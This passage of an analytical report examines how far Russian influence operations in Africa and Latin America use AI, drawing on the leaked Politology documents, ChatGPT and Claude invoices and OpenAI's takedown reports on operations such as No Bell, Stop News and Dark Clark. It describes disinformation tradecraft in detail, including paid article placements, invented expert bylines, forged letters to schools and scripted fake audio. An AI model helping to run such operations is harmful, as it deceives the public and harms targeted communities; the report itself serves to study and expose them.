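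Still, some of the increase is surely real. Russian-linked networks ran a campaign around the July 2023 coup in Niger, too late to be included in the April 2022 count. On 45 Telegram channels belonging to the Russian state and Wagner, material about Niger increased by 6,645% in the month after the coup. The percentage is so large partly because these channels had posted little about Niger before, but it reflects a deliberate effort. The Russian total also grew faster than the total for everyone else. Better detection should have raised all the totals, so this is some evidence that Russian activity increased, unless investigators had also begun to look for Russia in particular.

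#### How the figure gets older and larger

The 2024 count of 189 cases covered several years and every kind of sponsor, including African governments, political parties and militant groups. The day after it appeared, the China Global South Project's *New Research Tracks Chinese, Russian Disinformation Campaigns in Africa* (2024) wrongly said that Chinese and Russian entities had been responsible for 189 cases "last year".

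YAC News' *Russian networks and Israeli contractors spread disinformation across Africa*, published on 2 November 2026, still opens with the count of 80 Russian campaigns. The article correctly dates the count to March 2024, but its summary for search engines gives the numbers without a date, so someone who sees only a search result could take them for new findings. There doesn't seem to be a newer count. The Africa Center's list of publications on foreign information manipulation includes items up to May 2026, and none of them updates the total.

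### Budgets, staff and airtime

Budgets, staff numbers and broadcast hours would be better measures, because they don't depend on how many researchers are looking. Few such figures are public, and the head of MI6 gave none when she spoke of Russia's growing budget. For state media in Africa, the closest substitutes are the numbers of partner channels and trainees, but neither shows how much Russia spent or how long its programmes were on air.

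The best source on covert operations is leaked records from the Company, the network that grew out of Prigozhin's operations and reportedly now answers to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. Its budgets could show what the SVR was willing to pay for. Its claims of success are less reliable because it had an incentive to exaggerate its impact to justify more money each year, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank (FDD, 2026). A steady rise in its reported results could therefore reflect greater exaggeration.

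Researchers who look beyond the counts also tend to conclude that Russia is doing more. The CMS (2026), a research centre at the University of Copenhagen, says that Russian influence in Africa has grown significantly and has become more important to Moscow because of the war. This judgement covers military, economic and covert activity together, so it supports Kolga's general point but does not quantify propaganda.

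### The rise began before ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, nine months after the full-scale invasion. By then the EU had banned RT and Sputnik, the pro-Russian hashtags had spread on Twitter, and the Arabic services had begun posting more. ChatGPT can't have caused any of these events, and Kolga doesn't claim that it did.

The invasion explains a sudden jump in the spring of 2022 better than the other AI tools that existed at the time. Machine translation had been free and widely available for years, and OpenAI had been selling access to an earlier language model since 2020. Operators already had these tools before the jump, so neither is a good explanation for it.

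The war, the ban and the new tools overlap after 2022, so dates alone can't separate their effects. The methods investigators describe are more helpful. In its 2024 report, the Africa Center mentions paid African influencers, digital avatars, fake or misleading photographs and videos, and text copied from Russian state media. Some of the avatars may have involved AI, but the Center doesn't mention language models, and most of these methods had appeared in Prigozhin's earlier campaigns.

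AI is even less necessary to explain the expansion of state media. It could make the new Portuguese and Amharic services cheaper to run, but the Ukrainian statement doesn't mention AI. AI is a more plausible cause of growth in operations like the multilingual Pravda network.

To show that AI had increased Russia's output, investigators would need to know how much an operation published before and after it adopted AI tools, and how many people worked on it in each period. If output rose from ten articles a day to a hundred while the team stayed the same size, AI would be a likely reason, but if the team had also grown tenfold, the extra staff could account for the increase.

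## Russian operators and AI in Africa

OpenAI's records of what Russian operators typed leave little doubt that they have used AI in several operations aimed at Africa. It is much less clear whether AI is central to Russia's work there. The largest known covert Russian network on the continent spent 2024 paying journalists, buying space in news outlets and advising politicians. The evidence that it later used AI consists of two cheap subscriptions and a short statement from OpenAI.

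### Politology

Politology, also called Africa Politology or the Company, began as the influence arm of Yevgeny Prigozhin's Wagner Group. The United States sanctioned it in January 2023 for acting on his behalf. Prigozhin died in a plane crash that August, but his managers continued its work. Most of what outsiders know about their work since then comes from 76 leaked internal documents, totaling 1,431 pages in Russian, which an anonymous source sent to the editor of *The Continent*, a pan-African newspaper. The newspaper shared them with the journalists' network Forbidden Stories and other partners, and they began publishing in February 2026.

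The documents appear to be genuine. *Propaganda Machine* (Peruchon and Layan, 2026) says the partners checked them against open sources, earlier investigations and what European security sources knew. One partner, a group that investigates Russian networks, also showed them to Ivan Klyszcz, a specialist on Russia in Africa. According to All Eyes on Wagner's *A new chef in the kitchen* (2026), Klyszcz thought the unpolished language and the layout of the tables pointed to a Russian organisation.

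The claim that Politology now answers to the SVR rests partly on documents from outside the original leak. *Sixty Russian agents identified* (Layan, Peruchon and Álvarez Jurado, 2026) describes a questionnaire that preceded a meeting on 15 December 2023 between the SVR and Sergei Mashkevich, the head of Politology. The SVR's side asked how the network would spend its money so that the payments looked normal to Russian regulators. Politology asked for "a contact from the Service" to help it open a bank account. Five days later two obscure companies signed a contract, and the reporters believe that SVR money enters one and reaches Politology through the other. European intelligence sources also told Forbidden Stories that the SVR took over at the end of 2023. But Peruchon and Layan acknowledge that the financial link is hard to establish, because much of the money moves in cash. The SVR did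 not answer the reporters' questions.

In May 2024 Politology had 98 people in St Petersburg and abroad. In December 2025 at least 52 people were working at its headquarters, not counting those in the field. The network spent about $7.3 million over ten months of 2024, roughly two-thirds of it on work listed in its accounts as "political science" and the rest on placing material in the media. (Forbidden Stories' key findings give the sum in euros, but 660 million roubles was worth about $7.3 million at the time.) Its plans covered 34 countries in Africa and Latin America, with the largest budgets for the Central African Republic, Mali and South Africa.

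Much of the media money went to people who could get a story published. Ephrem Yalike, a journalist in the Central African Republic, could earn more than his usual monthly salary by writing three articles at $50 each. In August 2024 the network recorded 516 articles, posts and videos across Africa and Latin America at a cost of $340,000, or about $660 each. A placement in Benin cost up to $600, and one article on Libya cost as much as $10,000. Some outlets may not have known who was paying. Pulse Live Kenya told All Eyes on Wagner that it had labelled the articles as paid content, and that clients often come through public relations agencies that do not disclose where the money comes from.

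Politology also works directly with politicians, sometimes while planning against them. In Chad in 2024, its operative Maxim Shugaley worked at the campaign headquarters of the transitional president, Mahamat Déby. The leaked plan was to set Déby against his ally Succès Masra until both lost control, which would bring Chad closer to Russia. Chad arrested Shugaley and his interpreter that September and released them in November. The network also lobbied in Mali, Niger, Burkina Faso and the Central African Republic for "foreign agent" laws modelled on Russia's. Forbidden Stories reports that the network supported the African National Congress in South Africa outside diplomatic channels.

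Peruchon and Layan warn that the staff who wrote these documents hid their failures and took credit for other people's successes. In Namibia, the staff forged a letter in which a British MP appeared to admit that London was secretly funding the opposition. By their own estimate, the story reached 1.7 million people on social media. They also reported that the British high commissioner had denied the story on national television, which viewers in Namibia could have seen for themselves.

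The published reports on the leak, whose latest document dates from November 2024, mention no use of AI. Politology had a translation desk. When it wanted fake Facebook accounts, the woman who now runs its media department ordered them from a supplier on Telegram, specifying names such as Aminata Djerma and Oumar Koudou.

### The Central African invoices

Evidence that someone in the network used AI emerged in July 2026. All Eyes on Wagner's *The SVR arms Politology with ChatGPT and Claude* (2026) presents two invoices, from April and May of that year, for basic monthly subscriptions to ChatGPT and Claude, each costing a little over €20. The billing address was a building with tourist flats in central Madrid, but the email addresses led the investigators to Artur Tevosyan, who coordinates Politology's influence work in the Central African Republic.

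One invoice was in the name of David Denis, who had worked at the French embassy in the capital, Bangui, until January 2026. From March, media affiliated with Politology ran a smear campaign against him. All Eyes on Wagner suspects that Tevosyan chose the name as a joke. The name makes it more likely that the subscriber knew about the campaign, but it doesn't show that he used ChatGPT to write any of it.

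When the investigators shared the invoices, OpenAI linked them to a group of ChatGPT accounts and suspended those accounts. A representative said the users had mainly translated and summarised press reviews about the Central African Republic, and had also done open-source research. Anthropic, which makes Claude, said it was investigating but gave no further details before publication. The only evidence about Claude is therefore proof of payment.

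OpenAI's description suggests that the accounts were used more to follow the news than to produce it. A press review is something an office reads, so Tevosyan may have been preparing summaries for colleagues in Russia, though OpenAI doesn't say who received them. He may also have written propaganda with Claude or with accounts that nobody has found.

The article's headline goes further than the evidence. The invoices show consumer subscriptions under private Gmail addresses, and nothing published so far shows that the SVR bought them or told anyone to use them. All Eyes on Wagner's conclusion that Politology has been building Western AI tools into its everyday work is plausible, but the evidence concerns one coordinator and a few accounts. The journalist Harouna Drabo told the investigators that generative AI permits "industrial-scale production" of anti-Western material in Africa, but nothing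 in OpenAI's statement about these accounts suggests production on that scale.

Tevosyan also did not need AI to overcome a language barrier. He studied in Lyon and Paris, and ran a translation business in Paris from June 2023 to the end of 2025. ChatGPT probably saved him time on work he could already do.

### Three operations OpenAI exposed

OpenAI's cases show more clearly what Russian operators asked a model to produce. Its February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), describes two that the company calls "No Bell" and "Fish Food". OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes a third, the return of an operation the company had first disrupted a year earlier.

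| | No Bell | Fish Food | Stop News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | One ChatGPT account, likely in Russia | Accounts linked to the Rybar network, at least some likely in Russia | Accounts in Russia, apparently a marketing company |
| Language of prompts | Mainly English, with some instructions in Russian | Mainly Russian | Often long texts in Russian |
| Main output | Commentary articles and social media posts about Africa | Posts and comments in Russian, English and Spanish | French video scripts and posts about Africa, and English material about Ukraine |
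| Where it appeared | African news sites and Facebook pages posing as local media | X, Telegram and Rybar's website | Fake news sites, X, YouTube and TikTok |
| Audience OpenAI measured | About 3,000 followers for one Facebook page and almost none for three others | More than 150,000 views for the most-seen post on X, with no separate figure for Africa | 172 followers on X and about 1,900 each on YouTube and TikTok |
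| Breakout Scale | Low end of Category Four | Top of Category Three | Category Two |

#### No Bell

No Bell is the best-documented case of AI-written Russian material reaching African newspapers. OpenAI named it after an article arguing that Angola's president should win the Nobel Peace Prize. The user said the article was meant to annoy Donald Trump's team. The user sometimes pasted Russian comments, including detailed feedback on drafts, from a person described as a manager. Most of the content praised Russia and criticised Ukraine, Britain and the United States. Some of it dealt with local matters, such as court cases involving British soldiers in Kenya and the South African subsidiary of the German arms manufacturer Rheinmetall.

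Many of the articles carried the byline of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a researcher with a doctorate from the University of Bergen in Norway. OpenAI found 53 articles under his name and no credible evidence that he exists. Code for Africa, which investigates disinformation, confirmed 42 of them. Those 42 had appeared 77 times on at least 27 websites in eight African countries, according to *AI 'expert' exposed* (2026) in the Nigerian newspaper Vanguard. Vanguard had also published articles under Godsin's name, which were removed after Code for Africa contacted the newspaper.

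These counts measure how widely the byline spread rather than how much ChatGPT wrote, and OpenAI doesn't say how many of the 53 articles it matched to the account. Of the 77 placements, 45 were on platforms associated with one South African company, Independent Media. Investigators had already flagged 13 of the 27 websites in earlier cases of foreign manipulation.

In September 2025 Independent Media's newspapers ran a Godsin story claiming that the United States was secretly sending aid to Orania, an Afrikaner-only town in South Africa. The *Sunday Independent* retracted it on 3 October, but a YouTube channel with nearly two million subscribers had also made a video about the claim. The story's spread is hard to attribute to AI, because a human could have written it and the newspapers gave it credibility. At least one Godsin placement seems to have been paid for, since *The South African*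 labelled its Godsin article partner content and later promised tighter control over "paid content".

Neither OpenAI nor Vanguard's account of Meta's findings names a Russian agency. Code for Africa noticed that several Godsin articles appeared within days after the Russian news agency African Initiative reported on the same subject. In September 2024, for instance, African Initiative accused an American security company of destabilising the Central African Republic, and two Independent Media titles soon ran a Godsin article making the same claim. The timing suggests that the writers read African Initiative or shared its sources, but it does not suggest that African Initiative employed them. The paid placements resemble Politology's methods, but no published evidence links the two.

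#### Fish Food

Rybar, the Russian network behind Fish Food, has 1.4 million subscribers on its main Telegram channel. OpenAI's evidence about Africa consists mostly of proposals. The main user asked ChatGPT to translate into English a list of services for unnamed clients, including a bilingual "investigative journalism" website about Africa and paid articles in French-language media. Another prompt requested edits to a proposal for what looked like an election interference team. Other prompts concerned a campaign about the Democratic Republic of Congo, elections in Burundi and Cameroon, and ways to inflame protests in Madagascar. The most ambitious project had an estimated annual budget of up to $600,000.

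OpenAI found no activity on the ground that matched these pitches. The pitches show that somebody hoped to sell interference in Africa and used AI to prepare the documents, but not that any client bought it. The posts that did appear online were typical Russian propaganda, praising Russia and its allies and attacking Ukraine and the West.

Fish Food also provides evidence on whether AI makes propaganda popular. The user generated seven tweets with one prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. The most viewed tweet had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers. The least viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. Because one prompt produced all the tweets, the accounts' existing audiences most likely explain the gap.

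#### Stop News

Stop News most closely matches Kolga's remark about language barriers. Its operators typically pasted a long Russian text into ChatGPT, asked it to write a video script from the text, and then had the script translated into French. An AI-generated newsreader, made with another company's tool, presented some of the videos. For a video praising Russia's Africa Corps, the military force that succeeded Wagner, the operators also had ChatGPT write prompts for another company's video generator.

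The operators don't appear to have had a competent French speaker check the result. A caption in the Africa Corps video has *ces* ("these") where the grammar requires *ses* ("its"). The two words sound alike and ChatGPT's translation had the right one, so the error probably came from transcribing the soundtrack. The operators could publish videos in French without knowing much of the language, which would have been difficult a few years earlier.

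Videos on the TikTok channel had between 87 and 63,300 views. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone else had shared the YouTube videos or that the media had cited them. The company first rated the operation Category Three because it seemed to have partnerships with British websites. It lowered the rating because VIGINUM and other researchers later showed that the partnerships were probably fictional, and that the operators had exploited technical flaws to add material to the sites without the owners' knowledge.

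### African Initiative

African Initiative, which works mostly in the open, launched in Moscow in September 2023, a month after Prigozhin's death. It presents itself as an "information bridge" between Russia and Africa. Its founder and editor-in-chief is Artem Kureev, according to State Media Monitor's *African Initiative* (2025). His deputy, Anna Zamareyeva, is a former Wagner spokesperson, according to VIGINUM's findings in The Standard's *UK deals blow to Russia's disinformation push in Africa*. The EU sanctioned the agency in December 2024 and Britain in July 2025. It has offices in Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger, and Euronews (2025) reported that its Telegram channels had 70,000 subscribers in total.

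It also has a covert side, which France, Britain and the EU described in a joint report in June 2025. Bukedde's *Russia covertly targeted Africans with AI-generated posts* reports that VIGINUM linked Russia's "clandestine digital activities" to the agency, and thought that the Russian state, particularly its intelligence services, "likely" directed the agency. These findings may overlap with Stop News. VIGINUM has studied that operation too, and OpenAI cites its research. A count of Russian operations that use AI in Africa could therefore include the same one twice.

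African Initiative also trains and recruits Africans, so a pro-Russian article from Bamako may have been written by a Malian journalist who believes it. If that journalist drafted it with ChatGPT, the article would be AI-assisted and favourable to Russia, but Russia would not have used AI to make it. To attribute the AI use to Russia, investigators would need evidence that the agency commissioned the article or ran the account that posted it.

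### Videos of the Sahel's military rulers

The same problem is harder with AI-made videos glorifying the military rulers of the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara. A flattering video of Ibrahim Traoré, the leader of Burkina Faso, might come from a Russian contractor, his own government, an admirer in Abidjan, or someone seeking clicks. Praise for Russia in the script doesn't prove Russian involvement, because many of Traoré's supporters sincerely favour Russia.

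African governments and their supporters have their own reasons to make such material. The Institute for Security Studies' *Deepfakes are helping Africa's strongmen stay in power* argues that generative AI can spread deepfakes far more cheaply, quickly and widely than troll farms staffed by people. A ruler's supporters therefore don't need a foreign sponsor.

*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) describes AI-generated images, videos, voices and music that promote Ethiopia's campaign for access to the Red Sea. Former officials and pro-government accounts helped spread some of this material. Ethiopia also has a government-organised "media army", with paid activists and influencers. The case involves the Ethiopian state and its supporters, not Russia. Schroeder and colleagues think the most immediate risk in African countries at war may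 come from domestic governments and their challengers.

By contrast, the Africa Corps video from Stop News can be traced to Russia because OpenAI had the operators' prompts and could match them to the images. Without such records or a leak, a video about a Sahelian ruler is weak evidence that Russians produced it.

### How autonomous the operations are

None of the Russian cases shows an AI system running a campaign by itself. Schroeder and colleagues looked for "AI swarms", groups of AI agents that keep lasting identities, coordinate with one another and adapt to how people react. They concluded in October 2026 that there was "currently no clear evidence" of fully autonomous swarms conducting influence operations at scale.

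They rank AI-enabled operations by how much the system does on its own. At the lowest level, people use a model to write, translate or vary messages. At the next, people still largely direct groups of fake personas. At higher levels, agents change their messages or targets in response to engagement and, higher still, revise the campaign's intermediate goals. The Russian operations in Africa fit the two lowest levels. In No Bell, a user wrote prompts and a manager corrected the drafts. In Fish Food, OpenAI couldn't establish how the comments reached the accounts that posted them, so software may have done some of the posting. Even so, a fixed posting schedule wouldn't make the network a swarm.

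Schroeder and colleagues' chapter on Mali considers what a swarm could do there, and does not report that anyone has deployed one. They chose the country because a swarm might do particular harm there, given the war, the rival foreign powers and the pressure on journalists. In a survey they cite, about 68% of Malian media professionals reported concerns about censorship or said they censored themselves.

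The absence of evidence isn't conclusive, because an operator could run a small open-weight model on an ordinary computer without any AI company seeing it. Experiments show that models run this way can produce short political messages in the voices of different personas, but Schroeder and colleagues note that nobody has yet tested them in a coordinated real-world campaign. They expect operators to keep using people alongside AI, partly because models are still weaker in many African languages.

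### What AI replaced and what people still did

In the documented cases, AI did a good deal of desk work. It drafted opinion articles for No Bell and turned Russian texts into French scripts for Stop News. Rybar's user used it to write batches of comments, and Tevosyan or his colleagues used it to summarise the press. The AI newsreader did a presenter's job. Prigozhin's networks had hired people, including Africans, for much of the equivalent writing and posting, so AI probably lets a small team in Russia produce more than it could before.

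Writing was not the main expense in Politology's accounts. A basic ChatGPT subscription costs about €20 a month, but even if ChatGPT had written all 516 items that the network placed in August 2024, the outlets would still have charged to publish them. Two-thirds of the budget went on other work. That year Politology polled 1,133 people in the Democratic Republic of Congo and 1,024 in Mali. It organised a rally for Mali's transitional authorities that, by its own count, drew more than 1,000 people. In Angola it spent $3,400 on graffiti and a demonstration against a visit by President Biden, according to Layan and colleagues. It also paid informants in ministries, political parties and security services, who could give it information that it could not get from a model trained on public text.

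Rybar's proposal for election interference was edited with ChatGPT, but it also called for a network of local agents and large public events. Disinfo Digest's *Afrykańskie kadry Moskwy. Rosja odtwarza sowiecki model wpływu w Afryce* (2026), a Polish analysis, argues that Russia is reviving a Soviet approach built on education, alumni networks, local intermediaries and ties to officials. Russia has added digital tools, but the approach still depends on relationships that can last for years.

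People working in the country are expensive and can expose the whole operation. Yalike fled the Central African Republic by canoe after his Russian employers suspected him of being a mole and threatened his life. He then told Forbidden Stories how they worked. In August 2025 Angola arrested two men it said were members of Africa Politology, and police seized SIM cards, electronic equipment and cash from their apartment. When OpenAI bans an account, the operator can open another or switch to a different model, but a network that loses its people in Luanda has to find replacements who know the city and will take the risk.

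## Russian operators and AI in Latin America

Most of the public evidence that Russian operators use AI in Latin America comes from one operation, which OpenAI calls "Dark Clark". It had unusually visible results. Schools in Peru and Ecuador followed forged instructions, media in Peru and Poland covered the Peruvian events, and officials in several countries had to issue denials. But the operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports for a superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to create the material they spread.

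### What the operators used ChatGPT for

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, covers Dark Clark and a separate Iranian operation. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the people behind Dark Clark wrote their prompts mainly in Russian and appeared to be in Russia. Their targets included Argentina, Bolivia, Ecuador and Peru. They mostly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region, though some of their work seemed aimed at domestic politics, especially in Argentina and Bolivia. OpenAI did not say which Russian agency or company organised Dark Clark.

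The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). OpenAI could not identify the superior who received them. Lautman (2026) reports in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* that the operators also used ChatGPT to translate and edit material. Antoniuk adds that it helped them create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, some of which circulated online. Such fakes were a minority of their work, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

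The operators described their work in these reports, so OpenAI learned about activities in which ChatGPT may have played no part. An episode in OpenAI's own report is therefore not necessarily an example of AI-made propaganda. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that the operators were looking for a shortcut, as many office workers do, and that taking it helped get them caught.

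Some news coverage blurs this distinction. Johnson (2026) writes in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* that the Russian and Iranian operations used ChatGPT and other AI tools to create fake journalists and covert think tanks. BlackSeaNews' headline, *OpenAI виявила російську кампанію штучного інтелекту, спрямовану на школи*, describes a Russian "artificial intelligence campaign" aimed at schools in Ecuador and Peru. The forged letters to schools are the operation's best-known episode, but neither NPR nor Lautman says that ChatGPT wrote them.

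### The forged letters to schools

On 21 May 2026, schools in Peru received an email instructing them to hold a 10 to 15-minute event honouring three Ukrainian political figures. The sender's address purported to belong to Lima's regional education directorate. The pretext was a "National Day of Cultural and Linguistic Diversity". BlackSeaNews calls this day invented, but 21 May is the United Nations' world day for cultural diversity, so the date may not have looked strange to a head teacher.

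The instruction told schools to feature Stepan Bandera, a nationalist who led a drive for Ukrainian independence before and during the Second World War. Some Ukrainians admire him, but many Poles revile him because his movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. Russian propaganda has used him for decades to portray Ukraine as a Nazi state, a message Kolga described in his interview. If a school followed the instruction, its pupils would produce apparent evidence for that accusation without the operators having to write an article making it.

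Evidence from Peru confirms that the forgery existed. In *Oficio Múltiple N.° 00018-2026* (2026), UGEL 06, a local education authority in Lima, told schools that the directive was false and that they must not carry it out or pass it on. The Ukrainian embassy had said it neither coordinated the event nor sent any documents about it. The authority also listed irregularities in the directive, which required photographs and video of the event, asked schools to send them to an unofficial email address, and offered money without any administrative basis. The link to Russia comes from OpenAI, which had the operators' own account of the scheme.

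According to that account, some schools complied and sent back photographs. It is unclear how many did, but the Peruvian outlet Extra reported one such event. The operators then claimed to have placed stories about the events in the Peruvian and Polish press. Lautman reports that OpenAI found matching articles in both countries. This confirms that the story reached the press in both places, but not that the operators placed every article, since an editor in Warsaw could have found a controversy about Bandera without their help.

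The Polish article that NPR cites appeared on 2 July in *Myśl Polska*, a nationalist publication whose readers were likely to be interested in Bandera. A far-right Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting an entry ban for people who professed support for Bandera. The story had already reached Poland before the fake came to light. According to BlackSeaNews, that happened only about two months after the emails, when the Ukrainian embassy made a formal inquiry and Peru's education ministry issued a warning.

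At least one event about Ukraine in a Lima school may have been ordinary embassy outreach rather than part of this scheme. On 26 June La Razón's *Embajada de Ucrania lleva actividad cultural y educativa a colegio* (2026) described a cultural activity at a school in the San Borja district as the Ukrainian embassy's own. No published evidence links it to Dark Clark. If embassies do hold such events, a forged request for one would be easier to believe.

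The operators used the same method in Ecuador, where the forged instructions told schools to hold a ceremony swearing loyalty to President Daniel Noboa and Erik Prince, the American founder of the private military company Blackwater. Noboa had announced an alliance with Prince against organised crime in March 2025, so the forgery exaggerated a real and controversial relationship. Some schools obeyed, causing a scandal in regional media and drawing public condemnation from the education minister, according to BlackSeaNews, which took its account from two other outlets. The episode embarrassed Ecuador's government and did not involve Ukraine.

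Both schemes relied on schools' habit of obeying official letters. The letters had to be in plausible bureaucratic Spanish, which ChatGPT could have helped a Russian speaker write. But any competent translator could also have written a short letter, and someone still had to know which education office schools answer to and which request would cause trouble.

### Fake recordings and rumours

Dark Clark also spread false stories online. In March 2026 the Ecuadorian fact-checker Lupa Media examined a TikTok video claiming that Ecuador's government was using shell companies to recruit citizens to fight for Ukraine. Johnson reports that the operators also made and spread fake audio of the Ukrainian consul in Ecuador insulting Ecuadorians.

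In Bolivia, the operators exploited anti-government protests in May. They released a recording in which a supposed employee of the state water company said the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The government denied this. The story did not mention Ukraine, and it could have frightened people who had no interest in the war.

OpenAI says ChatGPT wrote scripts for fake recordings. A person or another AI tool probably supplied the voices, and OpenAI could not see that step.

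The denials and fact-checks are good evidence that the stories circulated widely enough for someone to respond, but weaker evidence of who made them, because a fact-checker can usually establish that a video is false without discovering its author. To find out who made the stories, OpenAI had to compare the public material with what the operators had typed.

The operators claimed credit for other stories, including one about a Brazilian influencer sold to Ukraine and rumours that Bolivian banks would limit cash withdrawals. According to BlackSeaNews, they also asked ChatGPT to find real incidents that they could pass off as their own work, so a rumour in their reports may have started with someone else.

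### The Social Research Center

The operation takes half of its name from "Mia Clark", an invented person who supposedly led the Social Research Center. This front organisation described itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and India's relations with the region. The subject has no obvious connection to Russia or Ukraine, which may be partly why it was chosen as a cover.

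The operators used Clark's name to hire researchers in Latin America, pay their salaries and direct their work. The researchers interviewed experts and wrote reports. OpenAI believes they acted in good faith and did not know that their employer was Russian. It inferred that the Russians controlled the center from prompts in which they discussed wage scales and whom to hire or fire, according to Johnson. People only watching the center would have had little reason to make such decisions.

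OpenAI identified more than 60 articles from the center, many with original research, unlike the International Burke Institute, which mostly published copied work under other people's names. OpenAI called the center the most complex attempt to run a front identity that it had disrupted in two and a half years. NPR reports that the company compared the center to a 2020 Russian operation in which people linked to Prigozhin's Internet Research Agency posed as an independent news outlet.

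It is less clear what the Russians gained from the center. Johnson describes it as a way to seed propaganda in news reporting, but Lautman describes researchers doing legitimate work. Both accounts could be true if the honest articles were meant to build a reputation that the operators could use later. The interviews may also have been valuable in themselves, because they gave people in Russia contacts among Latin American experts and a way to ask them questions. No public document confirms either motive.

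The center is evidence that AI has not replaced local staff. The operators had ChatGPT, which could have produced 60 articles about India and Latin America in an afternoon at almost no cost, but they paid people to write them. Original interviews and real authors are harder to dismiss than generated text, and an employee can attend a conference or call a professor.

### The Category 5 rating

OpenAI rated Dark Clark Category 5 on the six-point Breakout Scale, the first operation it had disrupted at that level. According to NPR, the Peru episode was decisive because a political figure responded to it publicly.

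That public figure was Polish, so the evidence for the highest rating OpenAI has given a disrupted operation partly reflects how sensitive Bandera's name is in Poland. The stories in Latin America still reached the press and prompted official denials, but a reader who sees only the rating might assume that a leading Latin American politician had repeated the Russian message.

Johnson presents the categories as degrees of severity and links the high rating to the fact-checks and denials, which makes the operation sound more successful than the scale implies. When the Bolivian government denied that it was about to cut off the water, it spread the rumour to new readers but also told them it was false.

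OpenAI checked some of the operators' claims against public sources. It confirmed that articles about the school events were published and that the Polish politician had reacted, and it cited fact-checks and official denials that seemed to respond to the operation's other fakes. It did not treat the operators' reports as reliable evidence of impact, because in some they exaggerated their success and in others they took credit for events they had nothing to do with. Bot Mutiny quotes OpenAI's warning that such claims "cannot be taken at face value". Politology's staff in Africa had also inflated their results.

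OpenAI also compared the case with the 30 covert influence operations it had exposed over two and a half years. Operations that got material into real media tended to reach further than those that relied on fake social media accounts. Dark Clark fits this pattern because its largest success depended on journalists in two countries.

### The possible link to Politology

In some of their reports, the operators claimed credit for stunts in Argentina that others had already linked to Politology, the network with roots in Prigozhin's operations. These included a fabricated story that President Javier Milei had bought expensive Cartier collars for his dogs, and graffiti against him in Buenos Aires. Lautman notes that the operators also repeatedly asked ChatGPT about Politology and the Wagner Group, and Johnson reports that they asked about Politology far more than about any other Russian organisation.

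OpenAI could not tell whether the operators worked for Politology. If they did, that would explain why they reported its stunts as their own and wanted to know what journalists had found out about it after its documents leaked. But they also claimed other groups' work and asked ChatGPT to help them find more of it. Politology's stunts in Argentina would have been attractive to claim, and a rival contractor could have had good reasons to study the network.

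BlackSeaNews leaves out the doubt and states that Politology ran the campaign. The leaked Politology documents can't show whether this is true, because the latest is from November 2024 and the school letters and fake recordings appeared in 2026. No one has shown that Dark Clark shared accounts with Artur Tevosyan, the Politology coordinator whose ChatGPT and Claude invoices became public in July.

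Argentina's government had made a related accusation more than a year earlier. On 18 June 2025 Manuel Adorni, then Milei's spokesman, said that the country's intelligence service had identified a group called La Compañía ("the Company"), linked to the Russian government and to Prigozhin's former influence project. He said that a Russian couple living in Argentina led the group and that it produced social media content, sought influence in local organisations, held focus groups with Argentines and collected political information. The Russian embassy in Buenos Aires rejected the accusation.

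The shared name suggests that Adorni was describing Politology. His statement supports the idea that a Russian network was active in Argentina before Dark Clark became public, but none of the activities he listed requires AI. The statement also came from a government that the network was allegedly trying to undermine, and the intelligence service did not publish its full evidence.

Other Russian activity in the region is easier to attribute but provides little evidence about the use of AI. RT has long run a Spanish service, and BlackSeaNews mentions a growing propaganda effort through Russian Houses, the state's cultural centres abroad. Rybar's operators used ChatGPT to write some posts in Spanish, but the language alone doesn't show whether they were targeting Latin America or Spain.

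### How well Dark Clark fits Kolga's remark

Dark Clark confirms that Russian operators have used AI in work aimed at Latin America. It also partly supports Kolga's point about language barriers, since people who wrote their prompts mainly in Russian had ChatGPT translate and edit material for a mostly Spanish-speaking region. How much they translated is unknown. The Social Research Center also employed people who lived in the region, which gave the operators another way around the barrier.

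The Iranian operation in the same OpenAI report is a stronger example of what Kolga described. Its operators wrote prompts mainly in Persian and used ChatGPT to polish long English articles and pitches to editors. They placed almost 100 articles under seven false names. Linvill described the Russians' use of AI as a shortcut, but he told NPR that ChatGPT helped the Iranians write English authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. He said this would have been much harder for an Iranian operation a few years earlier.

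Dark Clark gives much less support to the idea that Russia is flooding Latin America with AI-written propaganda. The center's employees produced most of its content, journalists wrote about the school events, and the operators used AI mainly to generate paperwork for their own side. According to BlackSeaNews, OpenAI thought AI had significantly improved the operation's language, scale and speed. Antoniuk quotes more modest wording from OpenAI, which said the Russian and Iranian operations closely resembled complex ones from before AI, but "used AI to make some of the workflows easier".

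The operators may have written more of their propaganda with other companies' models. Other Russian groups in the region may work differently, and no broader count exists for judging whether Dark Clark is typical.

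## Whether AI removes the language barrier

AI has made it easy for Russian operators to publish in Spanish, Portuguese, French or English. It has also made publishing in Swahili and Hausa much easier, but languages such as Bambara are still hard. Russia already had other ways to reach people in widely spoken languages, and nearly everything its operators are known to have published with AI in Africa and Latin America is in a European language.

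### What a propagandist has to do in a foreign language

A foreign propagandist has to follow local debates, write without giveaway mistakes, answer replies, and often produce speech or video.

Reading is the easiest of these tasks to automate. Prigozhin's networks relied on local staff, and Politology had a translation desk. A ChatGPT subscription now covers much of that work, and the accounts linked to the Central African invoices were used mainly for this. A rough translation is enough because the reader is a colleague who doesn't mind awkward phrasing. But a model can only summarise what someone gives it, so it will miss, for example, a radio phone-in that nobody recorded.

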